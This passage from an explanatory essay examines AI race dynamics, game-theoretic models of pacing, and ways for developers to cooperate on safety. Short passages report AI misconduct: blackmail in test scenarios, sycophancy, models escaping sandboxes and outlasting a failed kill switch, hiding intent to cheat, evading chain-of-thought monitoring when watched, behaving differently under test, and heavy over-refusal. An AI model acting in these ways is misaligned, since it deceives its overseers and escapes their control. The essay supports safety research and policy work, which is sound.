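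Both results have exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Information does less harm, and sometimes helps, when enmity is low. Lower enmity always reduces the danger in the model. If two teams have no information about capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and merging also reduces the number of teams.

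Later work gives a more mixed account of the effects of information about rivals. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against performance while knowing more or less about one another. In this model, states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have reason to compete harder when they learn that they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory likely.

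A race can also become more dangerous when one side is somewhat behind. In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a state that lags far behind, or that doesn't much mind losing, avoids using a risky technology. But a bitter rival only a little behind will cut corners, because that is its only chance of winning. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that could sometimes prevent this without outside enforcement. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

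Developers that agree to slow down need to know whether the others are keeping the agreement, and proof that a rival has slowed down gives a developer a reason to do the same. Armstrong's model leaves this out, because its teams choose their safety levels once and never make an agreement. These models therefore don't show that developers should keep their progress secret, although publishing a ranking of who leads may make a race fiercer. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

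### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Much of the pessimism about agreements comes from the belief that AI developers, or the countries behind them, are in a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, sets out when this is true. It models two countries rather than two firms. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that reaches artificial general intelligence first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of finishing first falls from a half to x.

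A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is its extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of coming first instead of second. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, where each country prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to accelerate if the other accelerates.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25, so that the gain is 20. If both countries hold back, each can expect 60. With a cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 70, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each. With a cost of 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, less than the 60 it gets if both hold back. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it does better to accelerate too, getting 30 rather than 10. So when the cost is 30, an agreement to hold back is worth keeping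 for any country that trusts the other to keep it.

Despite the paper's title, its model allows for either kind of race. Others think the second kind is closer to the truth. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions which make superintelligence seem worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers or loss of control over AI. They call this a trust dilemma. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), also rejects the usual label. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. The disagreement is mostly about how large the prize and the danger are, and neither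 has been measured.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose between restraint and acceleration in each round until one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, the threat of permanent acceleration can sustain an agreement, provided that in the meantime the countries do better under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. Companies may well not meet that condition, since better models bring in more revenue before anyone develops AGI. Companies that did meet it would still find restraint harder if they thought AGI was close, because they would have fewer rounds of cooperation to lose.

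### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

How fast developers can safely go depends on how fast safety work advances. This matters to alignment researchers, but the choice between a baseline and an accelerated pace leaves it out. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia model this dependence in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which they wrote in the month that Amodei called for pacing. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

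At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster may happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firm then pauses, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up, because the model it has already built still exists.

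A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at speed 1. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level move together along the safety threshold at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether and when to wait for it. Firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up.

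Fudenberg and Koh then use a standard test, Markov perfect equilibrium, to work out which patterns are stable. In such an equilibrium, each firm's plan depends only on the firms' present capabilities and the safety threshold, and neither firm can gain by changing its plan, whatever position they have reached. The paper's main theorem gives two cutoffs for the risk of disaster.

| Risk of disaster | Stable patterns |
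|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The risk in the table is what the paper calls the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing that starts at the threshold the same value as it has under the true pattern of risk. If the danger is the same however far capability has gone past safety, the effective hazard equals that danger.

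The cutoffs come from comparing what a firm gives up by slowing down with what it gains. A firm's capability grows faster by 1 − g when it races than when it paces. When both firms race, each gains α per unit of its own extra progress and loses β per unit of its rival's. Each therefore gives up only (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth when both pace instead. If the rate of disaster is higher than this, both firms are better off pacing together.

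A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α in growth, and its rival's progress still harms it as much as before. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above the upper cutoff. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, the harm a firm suffers from its rival's extra progress, which firms avoid by slowing down together.

Between the cutoffs, a firm does best by matching its rival, so it is stable for both to pace or for both to race. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. Public promises to pace, such as those that several heads of developers made in 2026, could help if rivals believe them. Below the lower cutoff, such promises could not help, because a firm would gain by breaking its promise even if it fully trusted its rival.

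Above the upper cutoff, joint acceleration is no longer stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in RAND's it is always stable. In the RAND paper, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, so the other avoids none of it by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so the leader can remove it for a while by slowing down to the safety threshold, even if its rival keeps racing behind it. When the risk is high enough, this period of safety is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up.

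### A worked example

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, and that the risk is 0.4 whenever capability exceeds safety. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it were ten years, a risk of 0.4 would mean about a 4% chance of disaster each year, and r = 3 would mean that firms discount future profit at about 30% a year.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Stable at a risk of 0.4 |
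|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

Between the first two rows, the firms' expected profit from pacing rises above their expected profit from racing. In units of current profit, racing forever is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + 0.4), or 0.417, at either speed of safety progress. Pacing forever is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)), which is 0.400 when g is 0.5, so both firms prefer to race. Raising g to 0.75 increases the value of pacing to 0.444, so both prefer to pace.

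But at g = 0.75, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then races again once the rival has caught up, gets between 0.400 and 0.417. It would have done slightly better by racing throughout. The difference is similarly small in an example in the paper where risk grows as capability moves further past safety. There, the leader gets 0.340 if it slows down alone and 0.345 if it races.

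In the first row, "racing only" means that two firms level with the safety threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing, even with threats of retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a stronger result, that such firms always race at full speed, but it applies only to firms that discount the future more heavily than these do. With these numbers, some partial or temporary restraint might still be possible.

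In the second row, an agreement needs a credible response to cheating. In the simplest one, each firm paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when racing is stable, this threat can sustain pacing if and only if each firm expects at least as much from joint pacing as from joint racing at every stage. This also holds when the firms' profits depend on capability in different ways. A single firm that expects more from joint racing then prevents the agreement, however much the other would gain.

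The firms also need to start pacing in time. If they are level but already past the safety threshold, they have to pause and accept the danger until safety catches up. With g = 0.75 and the other numbers as before, they would prefer this to racing only if the wait were shorter than about 0.06 units of time, or seven months if a unit is ten years. If the wait were longer, they would race, even though they would have been willing to pace had they stopped earlier. This is a reason to reach an agreement before capability is far ahead of alignment, even if alignment research is more productive with later, stronger models.

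### What faster safety progress does

The example shows that faster safety progress can make restraint easier to sustain. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the safe pace gets closer to full speed, so firms give up less by keeping to it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds generally in their model. Faster safety progress also makes racing somewhat less dangerous, which gives firms less reason to hold back, but the first effect is at least as strong. Speeding up alignment research and slowing down capability research can therefore support each other. A safety organisation that funds alignment research may help make an agreement possible, even if it never talks to developers about one.

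Fast enough safety progress will not always end a race. It would under any constant risk, because both cutoffs in the table shrink towards zero as g approaches 1. But if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past safety, racing can remain stable however close g comes to 1.

Greater patience and greater danger also favour pacing. Patience matters only if the risk grows as capability moves further past safety, because patient firms give more weight to the larger risks that come late in a race. At g = 0.75, reducing the risk from 0.4 to 0.2 takes it below the lower cutoff of 0.25, and the firms go back to racing. Safety work can therefore favour racing if it only makes a disaster less likely once capability has moved past safety. Work that lets developers safely build more capable models raises the threshold and favours pacing.

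*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a related effect, risk compensation, in races between states. When a risky technology becomes safer, states that had been avoiding it may start to use it, which can cancel the benefit or even increase the total danger. In that paper, states choose when to deploy a technology and how risky a version to use, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to advance, so the two papers don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that advances in safety may not always make rivals more careful.

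### What the model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, but there are several frontier developers. A third firm that refused to slow down could overtake the other two and expose them to the danger they were trying to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh don't work out what would happen then. Armstrong's model suggests that more competitors would usually make matters worse, although its teams can't respond to one another over time.

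In the model, safety progress comes from outside the firms and costs them nothing. In practice, developers pay for much of it and have to decide how much to spend. Slowing capabilities might also change how fast safety research progresses. If freed staff and computing power sped it up, an agreement would be easier to keep than in the model, but if the lack of newer AI systems slowed it down, an agreement would be harder to keep. A firm might also leave safety research to its rival, since both benefit from a higher threshold. That would be a second collective action problem, which the model doesn't include.

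In the model, both firms also know the risk and exactly where the safety threshold lies. Real developers disagree about both. In the example with g = 0.75, a firm that put the risk at 0.2 would expect to do better by racing, even if its rival put the risk at 0.4 and was willing to pace. Shared evidence about danger is therefore important, as Askell and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues also conclude, but it would favour an agreement only if it showed that the risk was high enough.

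The model doesn't include governments, which could punish a firm for racing or push it to stay ahead of a foreign rival. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't model states separately. They also leave out any concern firms may have for the harm a disaster would do to other people. If firms cared about this, pacing would be easier to sustain.

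In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, firms see each other's progress immediately. Real developers can work on an AI system for months before anyone outside knows about it, and Fudenberg and Koh find that delays in seeing rivals' progress make a slower pace harder to sustain.

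## What alignment work can competitors share?

Developers that can't agree to slow down may still be able to help one another with alignment. A company can publish a training method without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and if they never do, it loses much less than a company that postpones a training run alone. Sharing also partly addresses Nielsen's stability problem, because it lets other developers align their systems too.

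Developers can share methods, test one another's models, report incidents, pay into a common fund, or agree on a norm about training. These options differ in how much each company gives away.

| What developers share | Who gains most | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Developers that lack them | Ways to make better products |
| Tests of each other's models | The developer whose model the rival tests | Unreleased abilities, private test questions |
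| Incident reports | Anyone running similar systems | Weaknesses that attackers could use |
| Money | Outside researchers | Very little |
| A norm about training | Everyone who monitors AI models | Some details of training |

### Methods

Companies usually share a method by publishing a paper that explains what data to collect and how to train the model. Any developer can then use the method, and the company that published it cannot control what they use it for.

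Competitors have shared alignment work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, worked together on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). OpenAI later used the published method for ChatGPT, and rivals used it for their own chatbots, so sharing it also improved competing products.

Developers give less away when they share methods for checking a model. A test for deception helps a developer decide whether to trust a model, but it doesn't give the model new abilities. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another and a third scores the results. A rival can run Petri on an unreleased model without showing Anthropic anything.

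### Tests of each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved, but neither shared its models' parameters.

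Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree. In artificial scenarios that gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge of them. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models refused far less often but made more mistakes. The Claude models were also somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

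These results are useful mainly because a company designs its tests around the failures it already expects, and a rival may look for others. The exercise also gave both companies a public reason to fix what the other had found. The results don't rank the two companies fairly, though, because each knew its own models much better than its rival's.

The exercise took place while the two companies were in dispute. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. Safety testing is hard to separate completely from competitive use, since a rival that tests a model thoroughly also learns what the model does well.

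Both companies tested models that customers were already using, so the results could influence only later models. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Earlier tests could stop a dangerous release, but the rival running them would learn about the product early and would benefit commercially if its findings delayed the release. An outside tester such as METR would have less of a conflict of interest.

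### Incident reports

Developers exchange warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable weaknesses in AI models, threats from people trying to misuse or attack the models, and worrying new capabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the agreement works, because the information stays among the members.

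The incidents of 2026 suggest how useful such reports could be. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped the restricted environments in which developers test them. In one case on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Any developer with a similar switch would want to know why it failed. A rival could easily learn about the failure from a report, rather than from an accident of its own that could be very damaging.

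The company that had the accident has less to gain from reporting it. A full report could embarrass the company, invite lawsuits, help attackers get past its defences, and reveal what an unreleased model can do. Developers can reduce these risks by reporting only to one another or to a trusted intermediary, but the public then learns less. Developers also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds, too many for a rival to read one by one.

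### A common fund and a joint insurer

In October 2023 the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with an initial sum of more than $10 million. It pays independent researchers to study the most capable models, and especially to develop better ways of testing them. Researchers who rely on a company's money may hesitate to criticise that company, but a joint fund at least makes them less dependent on any single one.

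Researchers cost $150 an hour in Chen and colleagues' study. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 67,000 hours of work, or 33 people for a year. That is a useful addition to a small field but a very small expense for the companies. If test design is becoming the bottleneck, money for new tests may do more good than one would expect from the amount.

Developers could also insure one another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should be responsible for the risks of AI, partly to help governments design rules on liability and insurance. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons, and could then revise their answers, a process called the Delphi method. They ranked competition between developers among the most severe of 24 risks. On average they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe,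 such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. With practical precautions, five other risks stayed above 10%, but competition did not. These figures are opinions, but they suggest the experts thought something could be done about racing.

An insurer owned jointly by the developers would be one such precaution. Members would pay into a pool that covers their accidents, giving each a financial reason to care how careful the others are. The insurer could also inspect members and charge careless ones more. American nuclear operators already have such an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers the industry's own safety inspections when it sets premiums.

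Joint insurance works only if each developer's premium reflects the danger it poses. If five developers contribute equally and one causes a $1 billion accident, it pays only $200 million through the pool, so it has less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured. To avoid this, the insurer would have to measure how risky each developer is, which nobody yet knows how to do well. No pool could cover a global catastrophe either, so joint insurance is better suited to accidents on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face.

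### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI models can read it for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several safety organisations asked developers to preserve this ability. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), calls it a new but fragile opportunity.

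On a hard problem a model needs to write down intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper for long division, so it can't easily keep a complicated plan out of the text. But changes in training or design could end this. Rewarding a model only for correct answers may lead it to reason in shorthand that people can't follow. New designs may let models reason in numbers instead of words. Developers may also train models to write reasoning that looks good. In another 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating.

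Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. If reasoning in numbers instead of words turned out to be cheaper or more powerful, each developer could benefit from ignoring this advice, and its rivals would then be under pressure to do the same. Following the advice doesn't require developers to slow down, but it could require them to give up a faster route to better models.

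The norm has held only in part. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Astra had begun to recognise when researchers were watching and to change its explanations, although it still struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. OpenAI measured the problem and published the result, as the paper had asked, but it still released one of the world's most capable models with less readable reasoning than its predecessor. The paper set no minimum for readability, so it's hard to say that OpenAI broke the norm.

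### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed in 2026

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said at a briefing in Washington that his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. The Bloomberg report, which appears in full in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), gives no terms, and the other two companies did not immediately comment. According to a Greek news report, Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the companies had published no joint statement of what the talks covered and had not said whether they would exchange test results.

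An OpenAI spokesperson said the talks began in July, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. In a blog post earlier in September, OpenAI's Lehane had promised to work with other companies on a voluntary scheme "with or without government support". He said it would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. So the three companies were working towards common standards, but there is no public evidence that they had agreed to share any specific alignment research.

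Nine days after Lehane's briefing, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave details of a planned organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that it was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. But a federal agency supervises the brokers' regulator, which can fine or expel its members. Nobody had said what powers the new organisation would have. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

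A fuller account in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four tasks for the authority: supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, working out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and accrediting auditors. The working group was still debating whether the authority should also test models itself, since a US government centre already does some of this. Possible scientific advisers included Christiano and Beth Barnes, the head of METR, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list.

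If the authority does these things, everyone would use the same definitions, which would make tests and incident reports easier to share. It would do less to spread alignment methods. Its membership is also uncertain. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and thought that companies sometimes set up such organisations to answer public concern.

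There had been no reliable report of a launch by early December 2026. Meanwhile, in November, ten developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear who would enforce the promises. Both are among the six companies that signed a separate accord with the Trump administration. At a meeting on 3 December, these six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company can do both without telling its rivals anything.

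### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leading developer could also offer to share its knowledge with a rival if the rival holds back. *The IAEA Solution* examines when such a bargain would last. It compares the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promise not to seek weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only 9 have. Civilian help is only one of the reasons so few have done so, and some critics think it has helped weapons technology spread.

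The paper models two states that accumulate knowledge of AI over many rounds. Each discovery brings some benefit, but some turn out to harm both states when either state first uses them. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a great deal, and the other suffers. In any round, the leader can offer to share discoveries in return for restraint.

Both developers can gain when the leader shares knowledge it has already tested. The laggard learns as much as it would have expected to discover by itself, at lower cost. The leader faces less competition and can take more time over risky technologies.

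Money would work less well than shared knowledge as a way for the leader to get the laggard to stop racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing, unless someone could enforce the contract. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. This bargain can hold even if neither side can perfectly observe what the other is doing.

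Whether a bargain is possible also depends on the size of the lead. When everyday discoveries are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if it is far enough behind. When those discoveries are worth more and a lot depends on coming first, a bargain is possible only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. If the prize for winning is high, the two can reach a bargain only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

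Unlike the states in this model, companies can enforce contracts in court, so the leader might only need to pay a rival to hold back, although competition law may forbid this. A bargain with one rival would also not restrain the other frontier developers. Most importantly, the leader has to share capabilities knowledge that would help the laggard race, because a method that only detects deception would not keep the laggard close behind. The bargain therefore slows development only if the laggard's restraint slows it more than the shared knowledge speeds it up.

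### Does sharing speed everyone up?

When developers share alignment methods without any such bargain, the main worry is that the methods will improve their products and speed up the race. In the 10-unit example, if sharing raised alignment work from 2 units a year to 2.2, researchers would be better off as long as it brought the dangerous capability forward by less than about four months.

The only numbers available for a real case are guesses about RLHF. Christiano's highest estimate of ChatGPT's effect is four weeks, which is about 2% of four years, so a method with that effect would only have to make alignment research about 2% faster to compensate.

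The effect also depends on who shares with whom. The first dangerous system will probably come from the leading developer. If the leader publishes a method it already uses, its rivals' models improve but its own don't, so the first dangerous system arrives sooner only if a rival overtakes the leader or the leader speeds up to stay in front. If a trailing developer shares a method with the leader, this directly speeds up the most advanced models but also widens the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's capability take more risks when they are close in capability, so it isn't obvious which direction of sharing is worse.

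Sharing information can make the race between developers closer even when the information includes no methods. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI proposed the figures as a way to measure the pace of progress, but each company could also use them to see how close its rivals were.

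Some topics are safer to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the risks of countries such as the United States and China working together on AI safety. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give one side a chance to harm the other. The paper concludes that two areas may be suitable for cooperation. One is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The other is shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for developing and handling AI safely.

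Companies have less to fear from one another than hostile states do, but more to lose commercially, so the same questions matter to different degrees. Protocols for reporting an escaped agent reveal little that would help a rival's product. Tests for sycophancy reveal somewhat more, because a rival can also use them to make its chatbot more reliable. Tests for help with biological weapons have almost no commercial value, but the test questions may be dangerous if misused, so developers may want to share them only with a few trusted testers. Training methods need the most care, because they can improve a model directly.

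Keeping a training method secret is also risky. If the method prevents deception, a developer that never learns of it may build a system that deceives people. A sensible rule would be to share methods that mainly prevent serious harm, even if they also make products slightly better, and to hesitate over methods that mainly make models more useful. Developers can apply this rule to RLHF only with hindsight, because few people in 2017 could have predicted how much money a well-behaved chatbot would attract.

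## Can an agreement slow capabilities and leave alignment work free?

When developers only share alignment methods, each can still build as fast as it likes. Several other proposals would restrict capability research while letting alignment research continue.

| Proposal | When it starts | What stops | What may continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous abilities | Work on that model and similar ones | Study and repair of the model | The model meets safety thresholds |
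| Computing-share pledge | Enough developers sign | Nothing directly | Everything, within the agreed shares | The contract expires |
| OpenAI's charter promise | A careful rival gets close to artificial general intelligence | Competition with that rival | Help for the rival | Not specified |
| Waiting period | A developer finishes a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to improve its successors | Use of it for safety and security research | A set number of days passes |
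| Capability limit | A model reaches an agreed level | Development beyond that level | Everything below it | Developers can monitor models well enough |

### Pausing after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a five-step process for pausing. First, developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. Second, if a model fails, its developer pauses. Third, other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. Fourth, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Fifth, all the developers resume work once the models meet safety thresholds.

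During the pause, the developer stops training the failed model, doesn't release it, and postpones training runs for similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, which it can do only if it has never let people download them. It stops publishing related research so that nobody else can quickly build a model with the same ability. Alaga and Schuett suggest, less confidently, that the developer should stop doing that research as well.

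Alignment work continues in the fourth step, where researchers can use interpretability to find out why the model failed and RLHF to make it safer. But RLHF is a form of training, and the second step stops training on the same model. So whether engineers may use RLHF depends on why they are using it.

Unlike a general moratorium, this pause starts only when someone finds a danger. That largely answers Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, since a model that fails such a test is probably strong enough to be worth studying. The pause also lasts as long as the safety work takes, much as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model wait for safety to catch up once they pass the threshold.

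The hardest part is deciding what counts as failing a test. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare because they are so intrusive, but the test must also catch dangerous models. They leave open both the threshold and what makes two models "similar", which could depend on their design, size, training data or computing power. A rival could therefore claim that its own model is different and carry on. A developer whose models are much weaker might not have to pause at all, and could use the time to catch up.

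Developers could also avoid a pause by running weak tests. If one failed test pauses every developer, rivals have little reason to complain about each other's weak tests. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI expects this to happen more often as models improve.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and developers that refuse face public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause together, and they could be liable for breaking the agreement if it is legally binding. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models and tells all the developers when a model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

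The voluntary version depends almost entirely on trust. A binding agreement reduces what Askell and colleagues call exposure, because a developer that pauses can expect its rivals to pause too. Fines reduce the advantage of continuing while others pause. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This strongly supports the second step, but it doesn't show that experts would want rivals to pause too.

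### Promising a share of computing power

A developer could instead promise to use a fixed share of its computing power for safety research. OpenAI pledged 20% in 2023, but the pledge bound no other developer, and OpenAI reportedly never kept it. A developer that keeps such a promise alone has to cut back on capability research or service to customers when its rivals don't.

An assurance contract could solve this problem, because it binds each signatory only once enough others have signed. In the comparison of two rivals, which uses invented payoffs, each developer gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and its rival gets 8. Without a contract, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. With a contract that needs both signatures, a developer that signs gets 10 if its rival signs and 4 if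 its rival refuses. A developer that refuses gets 4 either way, because the contract never takes effect. So signing is never worse than refusing, however little the two trust each other.

The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 12, but only if someone can enforce the contract after both sign. Otherwise each would sign and then cheat.

With more developers, the number of signatures required matters. If a contract among five developers takes effect once four have signed, the fifth can keep all its computing power for products and still benefit from the others' safety research, so each would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign. Requiring all five signatures removes this incentive to hold out, but it also lets any one developer block the contract.

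An agreement to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety doesn't cap the speed of capability research. In Gan's scenario, a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. Raising safety to 20% would take 15 percentage points from the other two. If they all come from customers, capability research doesn't slow down. If they all come from capability research, its share falls to 35%, and on Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, it becomes about 16% slower. But if the developer also doubled its total computing power, it would have 40% more for capability research than before. Alignment would gain on capabilities in each case, but dangerous models could arrive just as early or earlier.

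The owners of the largest computing clusters could sign such a contract instead of the developers. An owner that rents out processors may not care how its customers train their models. If safer training took more computing time to reach the same performance, owners might earn more by requiring it. But some owners, including Google, also build models, so they have the same reasons to race as any other developer.

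### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to assist a careful rival, typically once that rival had a better-than-even chance of building artificial general intelligence within two years.

OpenAI would be the one to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, so it could easily avoid the promise. The leading developer also changes often. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that America's frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to say which one OpenAI should assist. The charter also doesn't specify what kind of help OpenAI would give, so its staff could end up speeding up the rival's capabilities work instead of its alignment work.

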